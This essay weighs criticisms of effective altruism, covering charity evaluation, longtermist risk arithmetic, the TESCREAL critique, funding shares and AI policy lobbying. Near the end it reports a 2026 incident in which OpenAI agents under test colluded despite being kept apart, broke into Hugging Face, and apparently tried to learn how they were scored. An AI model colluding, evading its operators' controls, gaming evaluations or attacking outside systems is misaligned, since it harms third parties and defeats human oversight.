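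Chappell's dilemma refutes the claim that the movement's principles rule out political reform, but it does not show that people in the movement weigh the evidence for reform properly. A grantmaker whose staff are trained to read trials will find many good trials but may never meet a union organiser whose work would probably have done more good. Chappell sets such sociological questions aside because, he says, they have little philosophical interest, but Crary's complaint about how evaluators affect the groups they rate is largely sociological.

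Crary thinks that talk of doing the "most good" is confused. If it is, she can't also argue that local movements would do more good than bed nets. She needs another reason to prefer the movements, such as a duty of justice to people whom our own institutions have wronged. As a compromise, Chappell suggests that anyone who accepts such a duty should fulfil it first and then give whatever else they can as effectively as possible.

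In 2016 Mark Goldring, then head of Oxfam in Britain, objected that following effective altruism throughout Oxfam's work could mean abandoning children in South Sudan, where getting a child into school costs far more than in Bangladesh. Chappell replies with a hypothetical case in which the same money would educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling, and they would be no less abandoned even though Oxfam already works in their country. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off could still choose South Sudan, but would have to count each child there as more than ten times as important as a child in Bangladesh.

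The movement's donors have funded some work on institutions, including teams that advise Ethiopia, India and Rwanda on economic policy. This funding is small compared with the more than $1 billion that GiveWell has directed to malaria. The critics are therefore right about where most of the money for poverty goes, but they have not shown that it should go elsewhere. Even if a donor with $1 million knows that growth made South Korea rich, she can't work out from that how to make the Congo grow, though she can at least use the price of a malaria net to work out how many she can buy.

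### The charge that the idea is banal or borrowed

The writer Freddie deBoer called effective altruism a "shell game" in 2023. Omnizoid's *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* quotes his argument. DeBoer says nobody could object to the general idea of using evidence to do good, but anyone who asks what effective altruists add to it soon encounters debates about whether termites are conscious, or a proposal to drive predators to extinction for the sake of their prey. He calls the project "a machine for attracting nuts". He does not accept that these examples are unfair, and he thinks a culture that rewards extreme arguments will keep producing them.

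Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, agrees that the good part of effective altruism is not new, but cares more about who deserves the credit. Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist, founded a company in Rwanda that makes menstrual pads from banana fibre. As a student, she helped to study malaria nets and deworming in Africa. She points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement began, and that they won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2019. Duflo and Banerjee helped to set up a research centre for such trials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003, four years before GiveWell existed. In her view, Silicon Valley took over an established science, renamed it and used it to excuse reckless ways of getting rich.

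Scharpf and Crary both criticize effective altruism, but Crary distrusts the measurements of welfare economics, while Scharpf thinks they are excellent and wants the economists to get the credit.

Scharpf is right about the history. John Q (2023) makes the same point in the movement's favour in *In defence of effective altruism*, noting that most economic research on welfare and development aid takes the movement's central premise for granted. But an idea need not be new to be worth acting on, and economists' trials do not by themselves persuade people to give away a tenth of their income. Scharpf's example also shows why comparisons matter. She reports that 18% of women and girls in Rwanda miss school or work because they can't afford pads, which costs the economy about $215 per woman. She does not report how much schooling or income a dollar spent on pads buys, or how this compares with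 a dollar spent on nets, though economists such as Kremer or Duflo would want to know both.

The best reply to deBoer is that most donors want their gifts to do good, but hardly any compare charities before choosing one. Omnizoid notes that people who give to help animals mostly support shelters for pets, although billions of animals suffer on factory farms. GiveWell raised $415 million in the year to January 2025, according to a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Even if all of that had come from Americans, it would have been less than 0.1% of the more than $500 billion they give to charity each year.

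DeBoer is right that the movement attracts people who enjoy strange arguments. Omnizoid concedes this and replies that people odd enough to give a tenth of their income to strangers abroad are also more likely to take odd ideas about animals seriously. But deBoer's examples give donors no reason to stop buying bed nets, since they can do so without having any opinion about termites.

In *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers*, Chappell asks why critics who share the goal of helping people haven't started a rival movement that does it better. Scharpf could answer that development economists are already doing so, at least in research. It is harder to name a rival that persuades ordinary people to give large sums based on that research.

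### What the movement has achieved

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, offered a different defence just after the OpenAI crisis. Alexander (2023), in *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, listed what the movement had done in about ten years. He credited it with:

- saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria;
- treating 25 million cases of chronic parasite infection;
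- giving 5 million people clean drinking water;
- supporting clinical trials of two malaria vaccines;
- persuading farms to take 400 million chickens out of cages.

He estimated that the movement's charities were by then saving about 50,000 lives a year. Ending American deaths from gun violence, AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, would together save about 44,000. He argued that if effective altruists had achieved those things, nobody would say they had only caused drama in boardrooms.

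The 200,000 is a rough figure. Alexander's footnotes show that he started with the 185,000 deaths the Against Malaria Foundation said it had prevented, added the lives saved by several years of grants to Malaria Consortium at about $5,000 a life, and rounded the result. For the parasite treatments, he took $50 million in grants, assumed half went on overheads, and divided the rest by $1 a child. He admits that the benefits of deworming are controversial. More recently, GiveWell estimated that its malaria grants over nineteen years will save more than 235,000 lives, so his total was about the right size if GiveWell's models are accurate.

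One commenter on Pablo's repost of the essay (2023) thought Alexander had shown that the movement had done some very good things, but not that its overall effect on the world was positive. Many of its most committed members care most about AI, and the bed nets provide little evidence about whether their AI work has helped. Alexander's list is a much better answer to critics of the poverty work. Crary and deBoer can reply that some other use of the money might have done more, and they may be right, but they would have to show that it would have done more good than saving roughly 200,000 lives.

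### The aid cuts of 2025

Early in 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, then dismantled USAID, the agency that delivered much of it. *Want to help save the most lives possible* cites a tracker that attributes about 600,000 deaths to USAID's collapse, and modelling that suggests continued cuts could cause more than 14 million deaths by 2030. Such models start from estimates of how many lives the programmes were saving, so they show how much was at stake if aid works, but can't be used to prove to a sceptic that it does.

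The cuts tested the charge that effective altruists ignore politics, and the movement's funders did respond to them. GiveWell made grants to meet urgent needs and supported advisers who helped governments to cope. It also had its malaria team look for places where the cuts had widened gaps in the supply of nets (GiveWell, 2026). In December 2025 Coefficient Giving renewed its support for GiveWell's programmes early and promised $175 million for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Months later it raised the sum much further. GiveWell expected to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, compared with $397 million in the year to January 2025.

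This work was quick and useful, but effective altruists gave far more attention to filling the gaps than to preventing them. Some people with ties to the movement did lobby Congress to restore American money for Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and they won some support from both parties. So it is false that effective altruists never engage in politics over poverty.

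Gavi's funding shortfall shows how much that balance could matter. Gavi asked governments and other donors for at least $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion. Its chief executive has said that every $1.5 billion it lacks puts 1.1 million lives at risk, so the shortfall could cost about two million lives. That is roughly nine times as many as GiveWell expects to save with all its malaria grants over nineteen years. Before 2025, a critic could have used the movement's own methods to argue for spending much more on defending aid budgets. Perhaps no lobbying would have stopped this administration, but even a 1% chance of preventing that loss would have been equivalent to saving about 20,000 lives in expectation.

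The cuts also damaged the evidence that evaluators rely on. In February 2025 USAID stopped paying for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in poor countries about births, illness and deaths. GiveWell can't estimate how many lives a medicine saves without knowing how many children die. Crary argues that measuring single programmes draws attention away from institutions, and these measurements depended on an institution that one government could stop funding.

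Wenar's complaint about accountability has also become more pressing. Congress can restore an aid budget, and American voters can elect a different Congress. Congolese parents never had a vote on American aid, and they have none on Good Ventures, a married couple's foundation that is paying $212 million for their malaria nets. If the couple lost interest in malaria, voters in either country would have no way to restore the money.

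## Objections to its concern with the far future and AI

If Good Ventures ever loses interest in malaria, artificial intelligence will probably be the reason. Many critics who don't object to bednets disagree with effective altruists about AI. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) describes a movement that set out to improve the logic of philanthropy "before morphing into something considerably stranger". The case for this stranger work rests on a short calculation.

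### The longtermist calculation

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. Longtermists count those lives, and in 2013 Bostrom estimated how many there could be. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

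Suppose this tiny cut in risk costs $1 billion. If the same money bought nets at $5,500 a life, it would save about 180,000 people, so reducing the risk looks about 550 times better. Nobody knows how much $1 billion would reduce the risk, but a donor whose estimate was a hundred times too high could still prefer reducing it to buying nets.

Some philosophers reply that failing to create a person harms nobody, or that it is foolish to stake so much on a tiny probability. David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, grants longtermists both points but objects to their calculation.

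### Why a high risk leaves less to save

People who think preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important usually also think extinction is quite likely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the second belief weakens the case for the first, because if the risk is that high and stays that high, humanity won't last long whatever anyone does this century.

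His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v*, provided humanity survives it, and the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) produces the same series without its first term. Subtracting the result from the original equation leaves rV = v(1 − r), so V = v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

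Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

The risk r cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to the value of the future whether r is high or low. If r is 20%, the cut lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the value of the future rises from 4 centuries to 4.1. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut raises the value from 49 centuries to 49.1.

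A tenth of a century means about a billion lives if a century holds ten billion, which is a great deal by ordinary standards. But very small cuts in risk are no longer worth much. At a 20% risk, Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a proportional cut of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is worth 500 lives instead of 100 million. The nets, at 180,000 lives for the same $1 billion, now save 360 times as many. Bostrom's figure assumed that if humanity escapes one disaster, it gets the full billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring the "background risk" of later disasters among the errors that inflate the leading estimates.

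Thorstad also changes the model in the longtermists' favour. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, would still gain only about 0.56 of a century at a 20% risk. He then allows that later centuries may be worth more than ours because they will hold more people living better lives. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries at a 20% risk and nearly 50,000 at a 0.2% risk. So reducing the risk can have astronomical value, but mainly for people who don't think the risk is very high.

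### Whether the danger will pass

The best reply is that the risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or two. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and agrees that it could rescue the argument. Suppose the risk is 20% for each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. Humanity's chance of reaching safety is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that chance to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6%. A safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 16 centuries, or 160 times the gain in the simple model.

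The cut is worth that much only if the danger passes quickly. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

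Longtermists therefore need a reason to expect a steep and early fall in risk, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of humanity's reasons to prevent extinction, so uniting it with the rest could make prevention at most twenty times as important to it, which is far too little to support the argument. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad answers that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

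Thorstad leaves out the reason for expecting the dangerous period to end that matters most to people who work on AI. Bostrom and others have suggested that a sufficiently capable AI, if people build it safely, could manage all the other risks. Thorstad says in a footnote that this raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is a real gap in his case, but the suggestion may mean putting civilisation under the control of a single power, which many people would consider a catastrophe in itself.

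Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by 10¹⁶ and stops there. The result depends on a forecast about the coming centuries, which longtermists have defended much less carefully than the multiplication. The objection has little force against someone who thinks AI could kill the people alive today. Cutting that risk by one percentage point would save 80 million of those eight billion people, in expectation. Saving as many with nets would cost $440 billion, even if the price stayed at $5,500 per life. This argument doesn't depend on future generations, but it works only if the risk is at least one percentage point and the money would reduce it, and both are hard to establish.

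### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, think the trouble starts with where these ideas came from. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site. In 2024 they published a paper about it in the journal *First Monday*. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines roughly as follows:

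- transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely;
- extropianism: our descendants should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of minds;
- singularitarianism: people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism;
- rationalism: the community around LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

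Gebru and Torres trace all of these movements back to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who led the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, and later transhumanists hoped to improve humans through technology instead of breeding. The other movements grew up around transhumanism and involved many of the same people. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to why companies are trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that these companies are chasing a utopia that eugenicists would recognise, that eugenicists' prejudices survive among them, and that talk of "safety" helps them avoid blame for products that hurt marginalised people now. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build testable systems for defined tasks.

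The history is partly right. Huxley was a eugenicist, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he founded his institute at Oxford. But many respectable ideas have bad origins. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which sociologists use to study racism. Effective altruism has other origins, too. Singer was writing about a famine in Bangladesh, GiveWell's founders wanted better data on charities, and people can follow either without a theory of posthuman minds.

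The origins of these ideas would matter more if the people who hold them had also inherited the prejudices. Bostrom's email and some of the speakers at Manifest are evidence that a few people did, but they are much weaker evidence about the thousands of others to whom the acronym applies.

Brennan grants that the term is useful for describing what people who disagree about AI have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that Gebru and Torres think people in these circles no longer notice such assumptions,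 and Brennan more or less agrees.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets, and many aren't longtermists. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the answers of about 1,850 people to the movement's 2024 survey. On average they would give 35.0% of its resources to longtermist causes, 36.6% to helping people in the near term and 24.3% to animals.

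Torres has a better argument about longtermism itself, asking what would be "off the table" in pursuing a paradise for trillions of people. Brennan replies that longtermists mostly fundraise, talk to governments and look for persuasive spokespeople, as every movement does, and that they treat the grislier thought experiments as puzzles to solve. That describes their conduct fairly. But Brennan also admits that people who take these arguments seriously have to stop somewhere short of the monstrous conclusions, and that hardly any of them can explain why they stopped where they did. A movement can rely on its members' good sense for a long time, but Bankman-Fried showed that one member with less of it can do harm.

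Torres thinks the danger is real. Brennan quotes them as writing that if technology keeps advancing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres would slow or stop technological innovation, which goes further than most longtermists want to go.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Gebru and Torres think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discriminating against job applicants or spreading false news. *Nature* made the same charge in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the charge, quotes the editors' advice to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

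The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a range of dangers.

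In the first experiment, the items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Distraction would have lowered the second rating. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. But after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. Throughout, people thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

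So ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. But reading five headlines in one afternoon can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and the critics worried mainly about ministers, regulators and funders, whose time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

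*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at political attention as well and found the charge of distraction "largely unsupported", because concern about present harms had held steady or grown alongside concern about extinction. This is some evidence against the charge, but present harms might have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. None of these studies found the distraction that critics describe, but none tracked regulators' budgets or parliamentary timetables, where it would be easiest to see.

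### Where the money goes

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, one of the movement's funders, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Two weeks before the Jacobin article, Robinson of CEA had told AFP that for many years global health had received "much more money than AI", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

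Jacobin counted one funder in one year, whereas Robinson meant the whole movement over many years, including GiveWell's tens of thousands of other donors. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025. That sum probably includes some of Coefficient Giving's $150 million, so the two together spent between $418 million and $568 million on global health. That is roughly equal to the $490 million for long-term risk, not "much more".

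The true figure for long-term risk may also be higher. Jacobin took its numbers from the *EA Grants Database*, which collects what funders publish, often late. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so Jacobin's total is missing at least $160 million. In *Historical EA funding data*, one reader warned that Coefficient Giving's published records might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

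Robinson's claim fits 2026 much better. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its promise to GiveWell's programmes from $175 million to $1 billion, and its spending on long-term risk would have to double from the 2025 figure to match the $1 billion. But Coefficient Giving called the increase "a one-off surge", so the comparison could soon reverse. AI was one reason for the increase. The funder expects that if advanced AI goes well, the world will become so rich that poor people will need less aid later, which is a reason to spend the money on them now.

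It is harder to show that funding for AI took money from the poor. One reader calculated from Jacco's figures that spending on global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, while spending on long-term risk fell by 13%. Jacco at first concluded that AI was drawing money away from global health in 2025, then withdrew some of those conclusions when better data came in. Coefficient Giving's total spending grew by more than half in 2025, so it could spend more on AI without cutting anything else. Still, global health's share of its grants fell from 42% in 2017 to 18% in 2025, and the money spent on AI could have gone elsewhere. If malaria nets could have absorbed $490 million at the usual price, they would have saved about 89,000 people, and the work on AI has to do more good than that to be the better use of the money.

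Even highly engaged members would give longtermist causes about 39% of the money, far below Coefficient Giving's 58%. Critics who judge the movement's beliefs by its largest funder's spending will therefore overestimate how much its members care about AI. The gap also shows how little say members have in how the money is divided.

Jacobin also charges that AI safety grants circulate among a closed group of researchers and activists through fellowships, conferences and think tanks. Coefficient Giving's letter describes a good example, although it presents the case as a success. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work in the field, some of them at other organisations that Coefficient Giving supports. Alexander Berger,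 the funder's chief executive, mentions in a footnote that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

Any new field looks a bit like this, since a foundation that wants cancer research has to pay cancer researchers. But outsiders can count malaria deaths in a district that received nets, while the people best able to judge whether an AI safety grant did any good often work for another grantee, live with one or hope to become one. Coefficient Giving therefore needs judges from outside that circle more than most funders do, and Berger was right to disclose his wife's job.

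Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails effective altruists' own tests. It says the problem is no longer neglected, since investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and that nobody has a reliable plan for solving it. But the first argument confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe, and the lack of a plan would be a reason to do research unless the research were hopeless. Jacobin makes a more damaging point when it notes that some safety research has made AI more capable, including the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. If grants meant to reduce the danger have brought it closer, they could have done more harm than good, and counting fellows or papers would not show this.

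### Whether the worry was fanciful

*Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 *The Washington Post* called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". But the people who worried about it had predicted that AI would improve very quickly. Berger, who spent most of his career on global health, had doubted that prediction and was at first sceptical that his colleagues' work on AI was as important as they thought. In his March 2026 letter, he admits he was struck that the people who expected AGI soon had been much more accurate than he was. He adds that new models were passing tests much faster than most specialists and expert forecasters had predicted.

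Berger is not a neutral judge, because he leads an organisation that had already committed heavily to AI. But he is admitting a mistake, and anyone can check the test results. Ballan notes that members who deferred more to mainstream experts were less likely to prioritise AI. The members who deferred less turned out to be right about the speed of progress.

They had also predicted that AI systems would do harmful things nobody had asked for. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith,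 2026) reports that one of the two main groups OpenAI turned to afterwards was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start. So at least one of the grants Jacobin complains about paid for skills that a company outside the circle needed in an emergency.

AI agents that evade their operators' controls and work together against a target nobody gave them are no longer purely hypothetical. The break-in killed nobody, and 700 programs trying to find out their marks fell far short of threatening human extinction, so a reasonable person can still think extinction very unlikely. But critics who want the money spent on malaria now have to argue about how large the danger is and whether grants reduce it.

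## Money, influence and the fight over AI policy

The donors who pay for AI safety research have also paid for people who help politicians write AI laws. Some critics of this funding think effective altruists have paid to stir up panic about AI to hold the industry back. Others think effective altruists depend too much on the industry's success to give honest advice about it.

### The fellows in Congress

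In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about government staff whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy's grants. American law lets nonprofits pay experts, usually called fellows, to work in government offices. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a new programme of this kind. Its founders first worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service to pay the fellows directly.

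By the time of the article, the three senators that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". The senators' offices replied that senators made their own decisions, and one said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

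Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

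These answers may all be true, but Horizon could still end up with a like-minded group without screening anybody. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. Most people who apply for such a fellowship probably already think the risks are serious.

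Horizon listed its fellows and their previous jobs on its website, which is how a reporter could trace one to OpenAI. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a separate foundation. The comparison is a good one, because a voter can't tell from the title "Horizon fellow" who pays an aide or what the funder wants.

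The article's other main example was a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, emailed it to colleagues outside RAND in April 2023. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study AI risk. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that funders had no influence over its recommendations. Because the plan had already reached people who might act on it, Alstott's request mostly kept it from everyone else, though people in Washington often share drafts privately.

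### What the companies spent

Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were doing much the same thing, supplying about 35% of the money for six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme and asked his friends at the companies to pay for it. Horizon gave the programme $150,000. Two of Schumer's three senators took fellows from both this programme and Horizon's.

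The association said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Stretton objected anyway, and asked how people would feel if big banks paid for staff on the banking committee. His objection is stronger here than in Horizon's case, because these companies sell the products Congress was thinking of regulating.

Congressional offices accept outside fellows because they can't afford enough experts of their own. Travis Moore, founder of the fellowship programme TechCongress, told Bordelon that as a congressional aide he once had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, and having to do so made him deeply uncomfortable. An office that turned away every outside fellow might rely on lobbyists instead.

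In 2023 effective altruists did dominate this small field. One person quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank where Helen Toner worked, and $15.5 million to RAND for work on AI and biosecurity. With the money for the first Horizon fellows, the total was about $115 million.

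The industry soon caught up. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted evidence of a specific threat before he would legislate. In 2025 the industry set up $100 million super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The backers of one, Leading the Future, include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A second group, which supports President Trump's AI agenda, planned to spend at least $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s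 AI Agenda* (2026).

Each group's budget is over thirty times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows, and not far below the $115 million Open Philanthropy committed over about five years. The two kinds of spending work differently, since a super PAC can deter a member of Congress from supporting a bill but can't draft one.

Companies also pay to bring congressional staff to them. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that a nonprofit full of AI lobbyists paid for trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

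Neither side is fully open. Reporters found the first set of trips because Congress requires staff to disclose travel that others pay for. Super PACs have to name their donors, but the nonprofits that work with them usually don't. Open Philanthropy published most of its grants, which is more than many lobbying groups do. But few people had heard of Horizon, whereas what Nvidia wants from Congress is easy to guess.

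The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" now looks exaggerated. In *Generative Influence* (2026), Public Citizen complains that Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. The fellowships may matter more in the long run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to attract donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Stretton might consider that result, which a donor would call a success, to be the problem.

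### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. She named Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and said Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

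Weiss-Blatt is right that a few rich people paid for much of this work. But her $1 billion figure covers efforts to study or reduce the danger, so it includes technical research as well as campaigning, and Bankman-Fried's funding stopped when FTX collapsed in 2022. The groups on her map also disagree with one another. Some want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy funded safety research at the companies developing it.

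As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence about the effect of grants. If donors were paying for propaganda about extinction, it was not working well. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than extinction.

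Adelstein's point is weaker now. By September 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a poll that Nolan and Forlini cite. But by then there were other reasons to worry, since AI agents had hacked outside companies, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for slowing AI development.

Trump replied that the danger was a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that later that week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks repeated his charge. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was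 casting effective altruists as the enemy.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, after the company sought limits on military use of its AI. That dispute at least concerned a specific company and contract. The September campaign blamed effective altruism for a worry that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just expressed themselves, and neither company is generally thought to take orders from effective altruists. Three years earlier, OpenAI's staff had forced out two directors linked to the movement.

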